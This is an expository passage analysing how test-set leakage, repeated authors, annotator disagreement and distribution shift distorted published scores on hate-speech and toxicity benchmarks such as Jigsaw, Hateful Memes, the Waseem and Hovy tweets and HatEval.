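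The null model exaggerates the problem because it gives each submission its own random split, when all of them share one. Similar models therefore produce clusters of similar p-values. On a test of almost 200,000 items, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. In NeurIPS's 2019 reviews of the paper, one reviewer proposed a more exact conclusion than "little evidence", which fits the results better: the evidence that overfitting exists is strong, but its extent is mild.

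In most contests, the public-minus-private difference, averaged over all submissions, was symmetric around zero and stayed within two points. Five contests had larger positive differences. Two of these, the robot contest and one on brain recordings from only seven people, had non-random splits. The other three had 300, 418 and 500 test items in total. Roelofs and colleagues do not count these five as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. Based on a plot of the differences against test size, they suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, but note that a reliable recommendation needs broader study.

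The Jigsaw contest exceeds that minimum several times over, but many moderation benchmarks fall far short of it, and the survey has the least evidence on tests of their size. With 209 items in each part, two accuracies can differ by several points by chance, so a large gap in a small contest is weak evidence either way. A contest to predict voting outcomes may be reassuring. It drew 35,247 submissions, the most of any accuracy contest, yet its p-values roughly matched the null model. Its size is unclear, because Roelofs and colleagues list 696 items in each part in their appendix but 249,344 in the main text. If the smaller figure is right, tens of thousands of submissions caused no visible harm to a test smaller than OffensEval's. But the gap between two parts of 696 items has a standard error of up to 2.7 points, which could hide the one-point effects seen elsewhere.

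Excluding the contests with non-random splits is also debatable. Another NeurIPS reviewer argued that a split by person, as in the brain-recording contest, is a better test of how a system will be used. In that reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting is worst when the two parts of a split are similar but not quite alike. A moderation test that separates authors or periods would have such a split.

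The appendix lists all 120 contests in the survey, and the Jigsaw contest is not among them, possibly because Kaggle records a mean of several AUCs as a different measure from plain AUC. The Jigsaw result is therefore additional evidence. The survey's AUC contests look much like its accuracy contests, but Roelofs and colleagues could not compute error bars for them because Kaggle had released only each submission's overall score. They also left open whether the finding holds on other platforms, including CodaLab, which hosted the hate speech contests HatEval and OffensEval.

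The survey by Roelofs and colleagues covers scores and deliberately leaves out changes in rank, because chance alone can reorder teams with nearly equal scores. Their results support trusting a Kaggle score to within about a point, which is too coarse to rank teams whose scores differ by a thousandth.

### A new test set for hateful memes

The Hateful Memes Challenge, which Facebook ran in 2020, replaced its test set for the final phase. Contestants had to detect hateful memes, in which the image and the caption may each be harmless alone. To stop systems from relying on only the image or only the caption, the organisers included benign confounders, which are copies of hateful memes with the image or the text changed so that they are no longer hateful.

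In the first phase, teams could submit once a day and see their score on 1,000 memes. In the second, they could submit only three times in total, on 2,000 other memes, and those scores decided the ranking. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020), by the team that came fourth, reports the scores of the same three ensembles in both phases, with AUC on a scale of 0 to 100.

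| Ensemble | Development set (500 memes) | Phase 1 (1,000) | Phase 2 (2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 81.71 | 79.13 | 80.33 |
| Second | 81.76 | 79.10 | 80.40 |
| Final | 77.39 | 79.07 | 80.53 |

All three scores rose by 1.2 to 1.5 points on the new memes. If they had been greatly inflated in the first phase, they should have fallen. Their order reversed, but they had been within 0.06 points of one another in the first phase.

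The rise can't be read as a negative adaptivity gap, because the two tests contain different kinds of memes. Hateful memes made up half of the first test and 36% of the second. A third of the second test consisted of new benign confounders that the organisers had selected because VisualBERT, one of the baseline systems, misclassified them. These confounders should make the second test harder, and Lippe and colleagues describe it as challenging. If it was easier for their systems, though, it could have masked some inflation from the first phase. A second-phase score for a system that nobody had tuned on the first test would help separate inflation from the difference in difficulty, but their comparison has no second-phase score for any baseline. The rise could also be due to chance, since the approximation used above gives the difference between the phases a standard error of about 1.8 points.

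The development set gives a clearer example of wasted tuning. Lippe and colleagues averaged the predictions of several models and searched through 100 generations of 512 candidate weightings for the one with the highest AUC on the set's 500 memes. When they expanded one ensemble from 15 to 30 models, its development score rose from 80.65 to 81.36, but its first-phase test score fell from 79.06 to 78.98.

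Fresh test items don't help when contestants can work out the labels from how the test was built. *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (2020), the winner's paper, describes a set of rules that made the labels of some test memes almost certain. Adding those memes to the training data greatly improved the scores. Such rules are possible because the dataset pairs hateful memes with benign confounders that share an image or a text but have the opposite label. The second test also contained confounders, so the winner could have stayed ahead on it without a better understanding of memes.

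### Why an AUC of 0.989 is far from perfect moderation

AUC measures how well a system ranks comments, so a system with a high AUC can still classify individual posts poorly. *Vilio* (Muennighoff, 2020) describes the system that came second in the memes contest. On the 1,000-meme test, it reached an AUC of 82.52, almost equal to the human figure of 82.65, but it correctly labeled only 75.4% of the memes as hateful or not, compared with 84.7% for people.

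The labels are the other problem. In the Jigsaw data, a comment counts as toxic if a majority of annotators said so, whether the vote was unanimous or split. The public and private parts are both labeled this way, so comparing them cannot show how many people would disagree with a system that scores well. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) reports similar uncertainty for memes. A new group of annotators matched the labels in its first-phase test set only 84.7% of the time, even though an expert had double-checked the entire set.

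*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much annotator disagreement affects toxicity scores. It uses data from a later Jigsaw contest on unintended bias, a dataset of 1.8 million comments with four to ten annotators each. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists another 97,320 comments in each of that contest's public and private test sets.

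Simply counting every dissenting vote as a real difference of opinion would be unfair to a classifier, since people also misclick or change their minds. Gordon and colleagues therefore try to recover each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked about the same comment many times. Their data include 100,696 cases in which an annotator saw a comment again. Let *p* be the probability that an answer differs from the annotator's primary label. Two answers from the same person disagree when exactly one of them is such a slip, so the rate of self-disagreement is

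*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

They measure *r* separately for comments with different levels of disagreement. Where 55% to 60% of annotators chose a label, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes *p* about 17.6%. The next step corrects the vote on each comment:

corrected share = (observed share − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*), or zero if this is negative.

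A vote of 60% toxic to 40% non-toxic becomes about 65% to 35%. If the minority share is no larger than *p*, Gordon and colleagues treat all minority votes as mistakes, which makes the comment unanimous. They then draw ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and score the classifier against each one.

They applied this to a neural network built on the most upvoted design on the contest's discussion page, and to an imaginary oracle that always predicts the majority label.

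| | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, against majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Network, against individual labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Oracle, against majority labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oracle, against individual labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

Even before the correction, when the network's AUC was 0.973, almost half of its flags were wrong according to the majority label. The oracle's recall after the correction shows that about half of all judgements that a comment is toxic come from annotators whom the others outvoted. The network's AUC is 0.027 below the oracle's when measured against majority labels, but only 0.008 below when measured against individual judgements. Predicting the majority label better would therefore do little to improve the second score.

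Gordon and colleagues overstate the case when they call the oracle's results the highest that any classifier could achieve. The network already beats the oracle on recall, 0.499 to 0.494, and a system that flagged everything would have a recall of 1. A system could also have a higher AUC by ranking contested comments between the clear cases, because AUC depends on ranking and the oracle answers only yes or no. The claim does hold for accuracy, since no single decision can agree with more people than the majority's choice does.

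The size of the correction is also uncertain. A second way of estimating *p*, which predicts each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators, gives the oracle an AUC of 0.806 instead of 0.734. With no correction for slips, the AUC is 0.697. To check the method, the researchers used 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times and took each person's most frequent answer as the true one. The correction brought the AUC 35.5% closer to the value computed from those answers, which left most of the error in place. All three AUCs are still far below 1. On two tasks with less room for opinion, an oracle kept an accuracy of 91.1% (recognising objects in CIFAR-10 images) and 99.7% (choosing the right sense of a word).

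None of this gives a corrected score for the 2018 winner, whose system was tested on different comments and had to predict six labels. But majority votes decided those labels too, so differences of a few thousandths between teams' scores measure how well their systems predicted those votes.

Annotators may also differ from the people a moderation system serves. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) models every annotator separately, so that whoever runs the classifier can choose whose opinions decide a case. A jury for online toxicity, for instance, might include more women and Black people, who are frequent targets of harassment. In a field evaluation, practitioners put together diverse juries, which changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

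## The Waseem and Hovy tweets: leaked test data and repeated authors

Most moderation datasets have no third party like Kaggle to score systems, so researchers split the data and score their systems themselves. The best-documented example of what can go wrong is a set of 16,914 tweets from *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016), labelled as racist, sexist or neither. Waseem and Hovy found the tweets by searching Twitter for common slurs and for terms referring to religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities.

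Waseem and Hovy's best reported F1 score on these tweets was 0.74. Within two years, two other groups reported scores above 0.9. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, planned to replicate those results and then try the systems on other datasets. When they read the code, they found that both groups had let test tweets into training.

### Lost tweets and private splits

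The public dataset contains only tweet identifiers, so it shrinks as tweets and accounts disappear from Twitter. Zhang, Robinson and Tepper (2018), in *Detecting Hate Speech on Twitter Using a Convolution-GRU Based Deep Neural Network*, retrieved 16,093 of the tweets. In late 2018, Arango and colleagues recovered 14,949 tweets, 12% fewer than in the original dataset. Of these, 4,839 were hateful (racist or sexist) and 10,110 were neither.

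The classes shrink at different rates. An earlier paper on the dataset counted 3,383 sexist and 1,972 racist tweets, while Zhang and colleagues had 3,149 and 1,934, losses of 7% and 2%. A single account wrote more than 90% of the racist tweets, so if that account closed, a classifier would have almost none left to learn from.

There is no standard test split either. Zhang and colleagues held out a random 25% of the tweets, on which their neural network reached an F1 of 0.82. They compared this with the 2016 score of 0.74, which they took as published, and counted theirs as a new record. Their F1 is a micro-average, which equals accuracy when every tweet gets exactly one label, so a program that labels every tweet "neither" would score 0.68. They left out the 0.93 that another group had reported the year before. In that group's paper, a simple baseline classifier based on word counts scored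 0.816, about the same as Zhang and colleagues' record, though on different test tweets and with a different kind of average.

Random splitting also adds noise. With about 4,000 test tweets and an accuracy of 82%, two scores from different splits can differ by 1.7 points by chance. Some of the differences that Zhang and colleagues report are smaller than this. For example, on a dataset of 18,625 tweets that combines these tweets with a later set by Waseem, their network scored 0.82 and an earlier system scored 0.83.

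### Word features learned from the test tweets

The 0.93 comes from Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues' *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets* (2017). To build their best system, they first trained an LSTM, a neural network that processes text word by word, to label the tweets. During training, the network learned a vector of 200 numbers for each word. They kept only these vectors, represented each tweet by the average of its word vectors, and trained a set of decision trees to predict the label from that average.

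They evaluated the second stage by ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the tweets into ten parts and testing on each in turn after training on the other nine. But they had trained the first stage on all the tweets, including the test parts. Suppose a word occurs in only one tweet, which is sexist and in the test part. Training the first stage on that tweet's label has already moved the word's vector towards the region for sexist words. The decision trees are not trained on the tweet, but its average vector still contains some information about its label.

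Arango and colleagues first ran the method unchanged and got a macro F1 of 93.1 out of 100. They then trained the word vectors on only the training parts and changed nothing else.

| F1 | Vectors from all tweets | Vectors from training tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96.1 | 88.1 |
| Racist | 94.0 | 70.2 |
| Sexist | 89.3 | 60.9 |
| Macro F1 | 93.1 | 73.1 |

Recall on sexist tweets fell from 87.5% to 47.8% in the corrected system. Tuning might recover some of the 20 points lost, because Arango and colleagues kept the settings chosen for the version with the leak.

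Even so, little of the claimed advance seems to remain. Badjatiya and colleagues reported a gain of about 18 points over the method of Waseem and Hovy, using an F1 that weights classes by size. On that measure, the corrected system scores 80.7. In the original paper, the LSTM alone scored 80.4 and the word-count classifier scored 81.6. The comparison is rough because Arango and colleagues had fewer tweets, but the two-stage design no longer has a visible advantage over counting words.

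The original results contained some hints of the leakage. Passing the LSTM's word vectors to decision trees had raised its F1 from 0.804 to 0.930, a large gain for a change of classifier. Badjatiya and colleagues were also surprised that, with decision trees, random starting vectors did slightly better than vectors already trained on two billion tweets. The difference was 8 points when the LSTM supplied the vectors. Leakage is a plausible explanation, because a vector that starts out random can get its meaning only from the labels and so may retain more information from the test labels.

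Even after the correction, *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021) still cites the 2017 paper as showing that neural networks did 13–20% better than older classifiers.

### Copied tweets on both sides of the split

The second error is easier to make. In *Deep Learning for Detecting Cyberbullying Across Multiple Social Media Platforms*, Agrawal and Awekar (2018) trained neural networks on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, 12,000 question-and-answer pairs from the website Formspring and more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments. Abusive posts were a minority in all three datasets, which biased the networks towards labelling everything as not abusive. To counter this, Agrawal and Awekar oversampled the abusive posts so that each appeared three times.

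F1 on racist tweets rose from 0.70–0.76, depending on the starting word vectors, to at least 0.93. On Formspring, which had only 825 bullying posts, it rose from about 0.5 to 0.9.

Oversampling is legitimate if the copies stay in the training data, and the paper describes the copying as done "in the training data". But the published code copies the posts before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet can land in both the training and test sets.

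Arango and colleagues work out how much this could help. Suppose every hateful tweet appears three times and 15% of the enlarged dataset becomes the test split. A given tweet has copies on both sides if one copy lands in the test split and two in training, or the reverse. The probability is

3 × 0.15 × 0.85² + 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 ≈ 0.38.

A program could detect some hateful tweets just by flagging every test tweet whose text also occurs in the training data and passing the rest. Arango and colleagues take 38% as this program's recall. If half the test tweets are hateful, its F1 is 55% on hateful tweets and 76% on the others, an average of 66%.

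But 38% is a share of all hateful tweets, and most of those have no copy in the test split. Recall depends only on the copies that do. Take 100 different hateful tweets, which make 300 copies:

| Where the three copies land | Tweets, on average | Copies in the test split |
|---|---|---|
| All in training | 61.4 | 0 |
| On both sides | 38.3 | 44 |
| All in test | 0.3 | 1 |

The program catches 44 of the 45 test copies. This matches the expected recall of 1 − 0.15², or about 98%, because the program misses a test copy only if the other two copies are also in the test split. The average F1 is 99%, not 66%. A program with no understanding of language would beat every score published on this dataset, so the error is much more serious than the paper's example suggests. The abstract of the extended journal version, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2021), repeats the main conclusions and adds experiments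 in Spanish, but does not mention a correction to this example.

Data from a replication fit the higher figure. Dadvar and Eckert (2018), in *Cyberbullying Detection in Social Networks Using Deep Learning Based Models*, repeated the experiments of Agrawal and Awekar with the same models and five-fold cross-validation. Each fold tests on a fifth of the data, so a test copy has a duplicate in training with probability 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Without oversampling, one of their networks found 71% of the racist tweets. If, with oversampling, it recognised every duplicate and found 71% of the remaining 4%, its recall would be 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.71, or 0.99, which is what they reported.

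Dadvar and Eckert also write that they tripled the posts in the training data. Matching figures don't prove that their code contained the same error, but it is hard to see what else would raise recall so close to the level that duplicates alone would produce. They concluded that they had reproduced the original findings, though a replication that follows the original procedure exactly will also reproduce its mistakes. They then applied the method to about 54,000 YouTube comments, where oversampling raised F1 on bullying from 0.12–0.35 to 0.86–0.92.

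When Arango and colleagues split the tweets into training and test sets first and copied only the training tweets, macro F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6. F1 fell from 95.4 to 75.0 on racist tweets, from 94.6 to 75.5 on sexist tweets and from 93.4 to 88.3 on the rest.

Memorised copies account for only part of the 15-point drop. Copying hateful tweets before the split also triples their number in the test, and precision on hate rises when hate is more common. If the corrected system made errors at the same rates on such a test, and all its false alarms were non-hateful tweets, its F1 on racist tweets would be 84 instead of 75, and its macro F1 would be about 83 instead of 80. So roughly 3 of the 15 points come from an easier mix of tweets and 12 from duplicates.

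Agrawal and Awekar concluded that neural networks outperform traditional methods, but their word-count classifiers reached an F1 of 77.2 on racist tweets and 76.2 on sexist ones, slightly higher than the network's corrected scores.

### Two accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets

Arango and colleagues looked up who had written the tweets and found another problem, which a clean random split would not fix. Two accounts had written 65% of the hateful tweets. One wrote 44% of the sexist tweets, and the other wrote 96% of the racist ones. The full set of 14,949 tweets came from 1,590 accounts, of which 491 wrote all the sexist tweets and eight wrote all the racist ones.

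A random split puts tweets from each account in both the training and test sets. The classifier doesn't see usernames, but people repeat themselves, and a network can learn one person's vocabulary and favourite subjects. On this dataset, that would raise scores considerably. Arango and colleagues calculate that a rule labelling every tweet by the first account sexist, every tweet by the second racist and all others neither would score 87% F1. Their figure holds for an average weighted by class size. From the shares they give, F1 would be 98 on racist tweets, 61 on sexist tweets and 92 on the rest, so macro F1 would be about 84. Both averages are higher than either neural network achieved after correction. The calculation assumes that the two accounts posted no tweets with a different label.

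This shows only that recognising authors helps on this dataset. To find out how much the networks depended on it, Arango and colleagues split the accounts in three ways, each time with no author in both training and test, and averaged the results. The first system had a macro F1 of 43.9 and found 15.4% of the hateful tweets. The second had a macro F1 of 34.9 and found 3.5%. A program that labelled every tweet as not hateful would have had an average macro F1 of about 32.

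These numbers are not directly comparable with 73.1 and 79.6, which are for three classes, because the test by author has only two, hateful and not hateful. Merging racist and sexist tweets should make the task easier, since confusing one with the other no longer counts as an error, but the mix of tweets changed as well. Hateful tweets make up about a third of the full dataset and of the test set in the first split, but 59% of the test set in the second and 66% in the third. Arango and colleagues say that at least 85% of each class stayed in training, but by their counts only 71% and 72% of hateful tweets did in the last two splits.

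They also assigned the most prolific authors to training or test by hand. The account behind 96% of the racist tweets is in the training set in all three divisions, so the test sets contain almost no racist tweets. In the third division, the most prolific sexist author is in the test set and wrote most of its hateful tweets, so the score depends heavily on how well a system handles one person it has not seen in training. With so few authors, a different division could give quite different results, and the paper does not report how much the three scores varied.

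Splitting by author also reveals how little variety the training data contains. A network trained on racist tweets from essentially one person may fail on other people's tweets even if it never learned to recognise that person. The experiment can't separate this explanation from author recognition. Either way, a system that finds between 3% and 15% of hateful tweets by new authors is of little use to a moderator, and the results on random splits gave no sign of this problem.

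### Testing on HatEval and repairing the training data

Arango and colleagues next trained both systems on the whole dataset and tested them on 9,000 tweets from the HatEval contest, 42% of which were hateful. Both systems detected only about 13% of the hateful tweets and had an F1 on hate of 21.

To repair the dataset, they limited each account to 250 tweets per class, which left 5,576 tweets, 1,490 of them hateful. A few authors still dominated the hateful class, so they added all 1,430 hateful tweets from the Davidson dataset. This brought the total to 7,006 tweets by a wider range of authors. When tested on the HatEval tweets, systems trained on the new dataset reached F1 scores of 52.8 and 62.3 for the hateful class.

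| Macro F1 | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original method (three classes) | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Leak removed (three classes) | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No shared authors (two classes) | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| HatEval tweets (two classes) | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| HatEval tweets, repaired training data (two classes) | 51.6 | 54.1 |

Arango and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the spread of authors matters, especially as the repaired dataset is only half as large. The F1 on hate makes this evidence look stronger than it is. A program that flagged every HatEval tweet would score 59 on that measure, more than one of the systems trained on the repaired data and only 3 points less than the other. The share of hateful tweets in training rose from 32% to 42%, and the systems flagged far more tweets. Recall rose to 64% and 87%, but precision fell to 45% and 48%, barely above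 the 42% that random flagging would give. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 52% for one system and 56% for the other.

The repair also capped prolific accounts and added the Davidson tweets at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from these results how much each change contributed. A clean comparison would test each change alone and keep the share of hate constant.

Adding only hateful tweets from Davidson creates another shortcut. These tweets make up nearly half of the hateful class, so a classifier can do well by learning which collection a tweet came from. This may help explain why the systems scored 78.4 and 75.8 in cross-validation on the repaired data, even with no shared authors, but lost more than 20 points on HatEval.

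The ranking of the two systems also changes from test to test. Agrawal and Awekar's system leads by 6.5 points once the leaks are removed, trails by 9 when the test tweets come from authors absent from the training data, and ties on HatEval. It leads again after the repair.

### Why repeated testing is not needed to explain the drop

Leakage is by far the best explanation for the two record scores. When Arango and colleagues changed one step in each procedure and retrained the same network with the same settings, macro F1 fell by 20 and 15 points. A researcher who had never seen a test score would still have got more than 93 the first time they ran either original program.

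Some adaptation probably took place as well. Badjatiya and colleagues tried 17 combinations of features and classifiers, highlighted the best, and reported standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.025. If all 17 had been equally good, luck would have put the best about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, which is at most 4.5 points. That is enough to reorder most of the systems in their comparison, but far too little to explain a 20-point fall.

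The corrected scores of 73.1 and 79.6 may still be slightly inflated by adaptive overfitting. Arango and colleagues did not test the systems on new tweets collected in the same way, so their results can't confirm this or rule it out.

The effect of author overlap, a dataset artifact, might not show up even on such tweets, since many of them could come from the same few accounts. It appears only on tweets by other people.

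Preventing the leaks is simple: split the data before doing anything else with it. Splitting by author is harder because many datasets don't include who wrote each post. Davidson gave Arango and colleagues that information privately. The HatEval organisers refused to share it, citing European privacy law and arguing that hate speech detection should focus on language rather than users, so outsiders can't check HatEval for repeated authors.

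Dataset builders can avoid most of the problem when they collect the posts. Rahman and colleagues started from a random sample of tweets and ended up with 9,667 tweets by 9,534 authors. Only seven authors had more than two tweets in the dataset, and the most prolific had 15.

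## HatEval 2019: a test set unlike its training set

HatEval's organisers fixed one test split and kept its labels secret, which prevented the private splits and leaked labels that spoiled the scores on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. The English results are still hard to interpret, because phrases that marked a tweet as hateful in the training set mostly did not do so in the test set.

HatEval was part of SemEval-2019, a yearly round of language-processing contests. In its main subtask, systems had to decide whether an English or Spanish tweet was hateful towards women or immigrants. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (*SemEval-2019 Task 5*, 2019) collected the tweets by monitoring the accounts of likely victims, downloading the histories of known haters, and searching for keywords such as "refugee" and "#buildthatwall". At least three crowd workers and two experts labelled each tweet. The final label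 was the majority of three answers, one from the crowd and one from each expert. Only about 10% of the labelled tweets were hateful, so the organisers raised their share to about 42% in both the training and test sets.

The labelling rules are narrow. According to *RAFT* (2021), a benchmark that reuses the tweets and reprints the rules, a tweet counts as hate against immigrants only if they are its main target. Hatred of other groups does not count at all, so a vicious tweet about a man is labelled "not hateful".

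The English data consist of 10,000 tweets for training and development and 3,000 for testing. In each set, half the tweets are about women and half are about immigrants. *Towards Interpretable Multilingual Detection of Hate Speech against Immigrants and Women* (2020) reports that 9,000 of the 10,000 were for training and 1,000 for development. The Spanish data consist of 5,000 tweets for training and development and 1,600 for testing. Contestants received the test tweets without labels.

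### Worse than a coin toss in English

| Macro F1 | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.651 | 0.730 |
| Second | 0.571 | 0.730 |
| Mean of all entries | 0.448 | 0.682 |
| Word-count baseline | 0.451 | 0.701 |
| Labelling every tweet "not hateful" | 0.367 | 0.370 |

In each language, only about half the entries beat the word-count baseline, a linear classifier with default settings. Three-quarters of the 69 English entries had a macro F1 of 0.488 or less, which is lower than the score of about 0.50 expected from labelling each tweet by coin toss.

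The Spanish contest works as a control because it had the same organisers, the same labelling scheme and many of the same teams. The word-count baseline scored 25 points higher in Spanish than in English. Da Silva and colleagues at the Federal University of Goiás used a convolutional neural network and scored 0.488 in English and 0.696 in Spanish.

*CiTIUS-COLE at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Almatarneh, Gamallo and Ribadas Pena) reports an F1 of about 81% on the training data but only 36% on the English test. Systems usually do better on their own training data, so the score would have fallen somewhat on any test, but in Spanish the system scored 64%. For comparison, *MKJ at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) reports that one team's best macro F1 in a contest on polarised language changed between development and test by anything from a loss of 8.5 points to a gain of 4.1 across 15 languages.

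Adaptive overfitting to the test set would have raised the English scores, so it can't explain why they were low. Teams may have tuned too closely to the development tweets, but the Spanish scores held up even though the Spanish development split was half the size of the English one.

### The slogans that changed meaning

Stappen, Brunn and Schuller (2020), in *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection*, looked for the cause by training a simple neural network on the English data. It did well on the development tweets but wrongly flagged 1,564 of the 2,971 test tweets as hateful. Its recall on hate was 94% and its precision 43%. By these figures, it flagged about 92% of the test tweets and passed only about one in eleven of the harmless ones. This gives a macro F1 of about 0.37, no better than labelling every tweet "not hateful".

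A few phrases appeared in 80% of the false alarms. Stappen and colleagues then counted how often tweets with these phrases had the hateful label.

| Share labelled hateful | Training and development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "Build the wall" or "build that wall" | 97% | 35% |
| "MAGA" | 88% | 29% |
| "Illegal aliens" | 89% | 33% |
| All anti-immigration phrases | 92% | 34% |
| "Bitch" | 79% | 46% |
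| All English tweets | 42% | 42% |

In the training set, nearly all tweets containing "build the wall" were labeled hateful. In the test set, tweets with the slogan were slightly less likely to be labeled hateful than the average tweet, so a system that had learned the training data well was bound to flag too many tweets as hateful.

The leading entries had the same problem. Basile and colleagues found that the top three English systems all mislabeled the same 569 test tweets, and 507 of these were harmless tweets that they had flagged. In one, the writer fondly describes her mother showing off new shoes and calling herself a "bitch". In Spanish, the top three shared 234 errors, of which 76% were false alarms.

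Stappen and colleagues suspect that the organisers collected the test tweets separately, on different topics or in a different period. Basile and colleagues report that most of the training tweets about women came from two earlier contests on misogyny, which supports this explanation for half the data. But the tweets about immigrants date mainly from July to September 2018 in both sets, and the shift was larger for them (92% to 34%) than for "bitch" (79% to 46%).

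Two other explanations are possible. To raise the share of hate from 10% to 42%, the organisers had to leave out many harmless tweets, and they may have chosen which ones to drop differently for the two parts. Or the annotators may have changed their minds about whether a slogan about a wall mainly targets immigrants. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations. A direct check would be to mix "build the wall" tweets from both parts and have the same people relabel them without knowing which part each came from.

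### Reshuffling the tweets

Atapattu, Herath and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Detection of Cyberbullying Against Women and Immigrants and Cross-domain Adaptability*, tested how much the split between training and test data mattered. Their system combined three classifiers built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It scored 0.49 on the official English test, 16 points below the winning team, Fermi. The low score surprised them because an ensemble of theirs had scored above 0.9 in another contest. They found that every training and development tweet with the hashtag "#buildthatwall" was labelled hateful, compared with about 20% of those in the test set.

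They then merged all the English tweets, shuffled them and split them again in the original proportions. In every part, about 60% of the tweets with the hashtag were now hateful. After retraining, their system scored 0.73, the same as the best Spanish entries. They also retrained Fermi's winning method on the new split, and it did equally well, so its 16-point lead disappeared.

Atapattu and colleagues used only one random reshuffle, which they acknowledge as a weakness, and they tuned their own system's settings for it. Neither is likely to hide a lead of that size. If exactly one of two systems is right on a fifth of 2,971 tweets, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 0.8 points.

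The labelling rules probably limit how much further scores on the reshuffled test can rise. Atapattu and colleagues sorted 299 of their system's errors by cause. In 55% of them, the right label depended on whether the person addressed was a woman, which the tweet did not reveal.

Sampling error can't explain Fermi's win on the official test either. Its lead over second place was 8 points, several times what chance would produce on so many tweets. If the organisers had drawn another 3,000 tweets from the same source as the test, Fermi would probably have won again. But its lead did not carry over to a test that resembled the training data.

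### How the winning system was chosen

The Fermi team used a simple method, described in *Fermi at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Indurthi, Syed and colleagues, 2019). They turned each tweet into 512 numbers with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, a pretrained network, and passed these to a standard classifier, a support vector machine, with default settings. They also added synthetic examples of the smaller class to the training data to balance the classes.

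They had tried 24 combinations of encoder and classifier on the development tweets, and the one that won the contest tied for last. Its accuracy there was 57.13% and its F1 41.54%, while the best combination reached 71% on both. The low figures match those of a program that labels every tweet "not hateful". If 57.13% of the tweets are harmless, such a program has an F1 of 0.727 on that class and zero on the other, and weighting the two by class size gives 0.4154. (The paper calls its measure macro F1, but the numbers fit the weighted average.)

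A system that labelled no tweets as hateful would have scored 0.367 on the official test, but the team's entry scored 0.651. Either the team changed something before entering, or the classifier must have behaved very differently on the new tweets. Indurthi and colleagues suggest that the development and test tweets differed in distribution, but they do not explain why they entered a combination that had done so badly in development. Its development scores gave no reason to expect it to do well on tweets with a different distribution.

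Fermi also entered OffensEval, a contest on offensive tweets held the same year. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 6*, list the team 87th of 104 in the main task, and 31st and third in the two smaller subtasks. The main-task rank does not show that the HatEval winner was a mediocre method that won by luck, because Fermi's main-task entry used a different encoder, ELMo, and did not balance the classes (Indurthi, Syed and colleagues, 2019, *Fermi at SemEval-2019 Task 6*). The Universal Sentence Encoder with the same kind of classifier had the lowest F1 of 20 combinations on the OffensEval development data, but the team did not report a main-task test score for it.

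The 87th place is therefore evidence only about the general approach of feeding a pretrained encoder's output to an off-the-shelf classifier. Atapattu and colleagues' rerun is much better evidence about the winning method, which performed about as well there as a DistilBERT ensemble.

The OffensEval entry flagged too few tweets. It caught only 68 of 240 offensive ones and wrongly flagged 15 others. If the HatEval system was also reluctant to flag tweets, it would have had an advantage on a test where its rivals flagged too many, but Indurthi and colleagues do not report its errors by class.

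### Later scores come from different test tweets

Anyone can now tune a system on the official test, because the organisers have released its labels. Even just knowing that earlier systems flagged too many tweets would help developers raise their scores. The network that flagged 92% of the tweets had a macro F1 of 0.37. Flagging a random 42% instead would raise that to 0.50, even though random flagging involves no ability to recognise hate.

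But later scores on the official test do not show the steady climb that would suggest such tuning. The DistilBERT ensemble scored 0.49 in 2020, and HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on abusive Reddit posts, scored 0.516 in 2021, both well below Fermi's 0.651. The papers with much higher scores seem to have used different test tweets or a different measure.

Stappen and colleagues write that their best system would have come second in the English contest, with an F1 of 62.0%. Their figures are consistent with F1 on the hateful class, but the contest ranked teams by macro F1. Flagging every tweet as hateful gives an F1 of 59% on the hateful class.

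*T5 for Hate Speech, Augmented Data and Ensemble* (Adewumi, Sabry and colleagues, 2022) reports a macro F1 of 86.5% on the HatEval test for T5, a pretrained language model, and 71.7% for an ordinary convolutional network. It compares these scores with HateBERT's 51.6%. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) reports 77.3% for BERT and 75.6% for HateBERT. Its English test set has 1,000 tweets and its training set 9,000, the same sizes as the contest's development and training splits, so it appears not to use the official test tweets.

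Comparing similar models across papers shows how much the choice of test tweets matters.

| Macro F1 in English | Official test | Reshuffled, smaller or unclear test |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.488 (da Silva) | 0.717 (Adewumi and colleagues) |
| DistilBERT ensemble | 0.49 (Atapattu and colleagues) | 0.73 (Atapattu and colleagues) |
| HateBERT | 0.516 | 0.756 (Dang and colleagues) |

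The difference is 23 or 24 points in every row. Only the middle row compares the same system under controlled conditions. Dang and colleagues trained on seven English datasets together, which may have raised their score. Still, the first row suggests that Adewumi and colleagues did not test on the official split, since an ordinary convolutional network is unlikely to have beaten the contest winner by more than 6 points.

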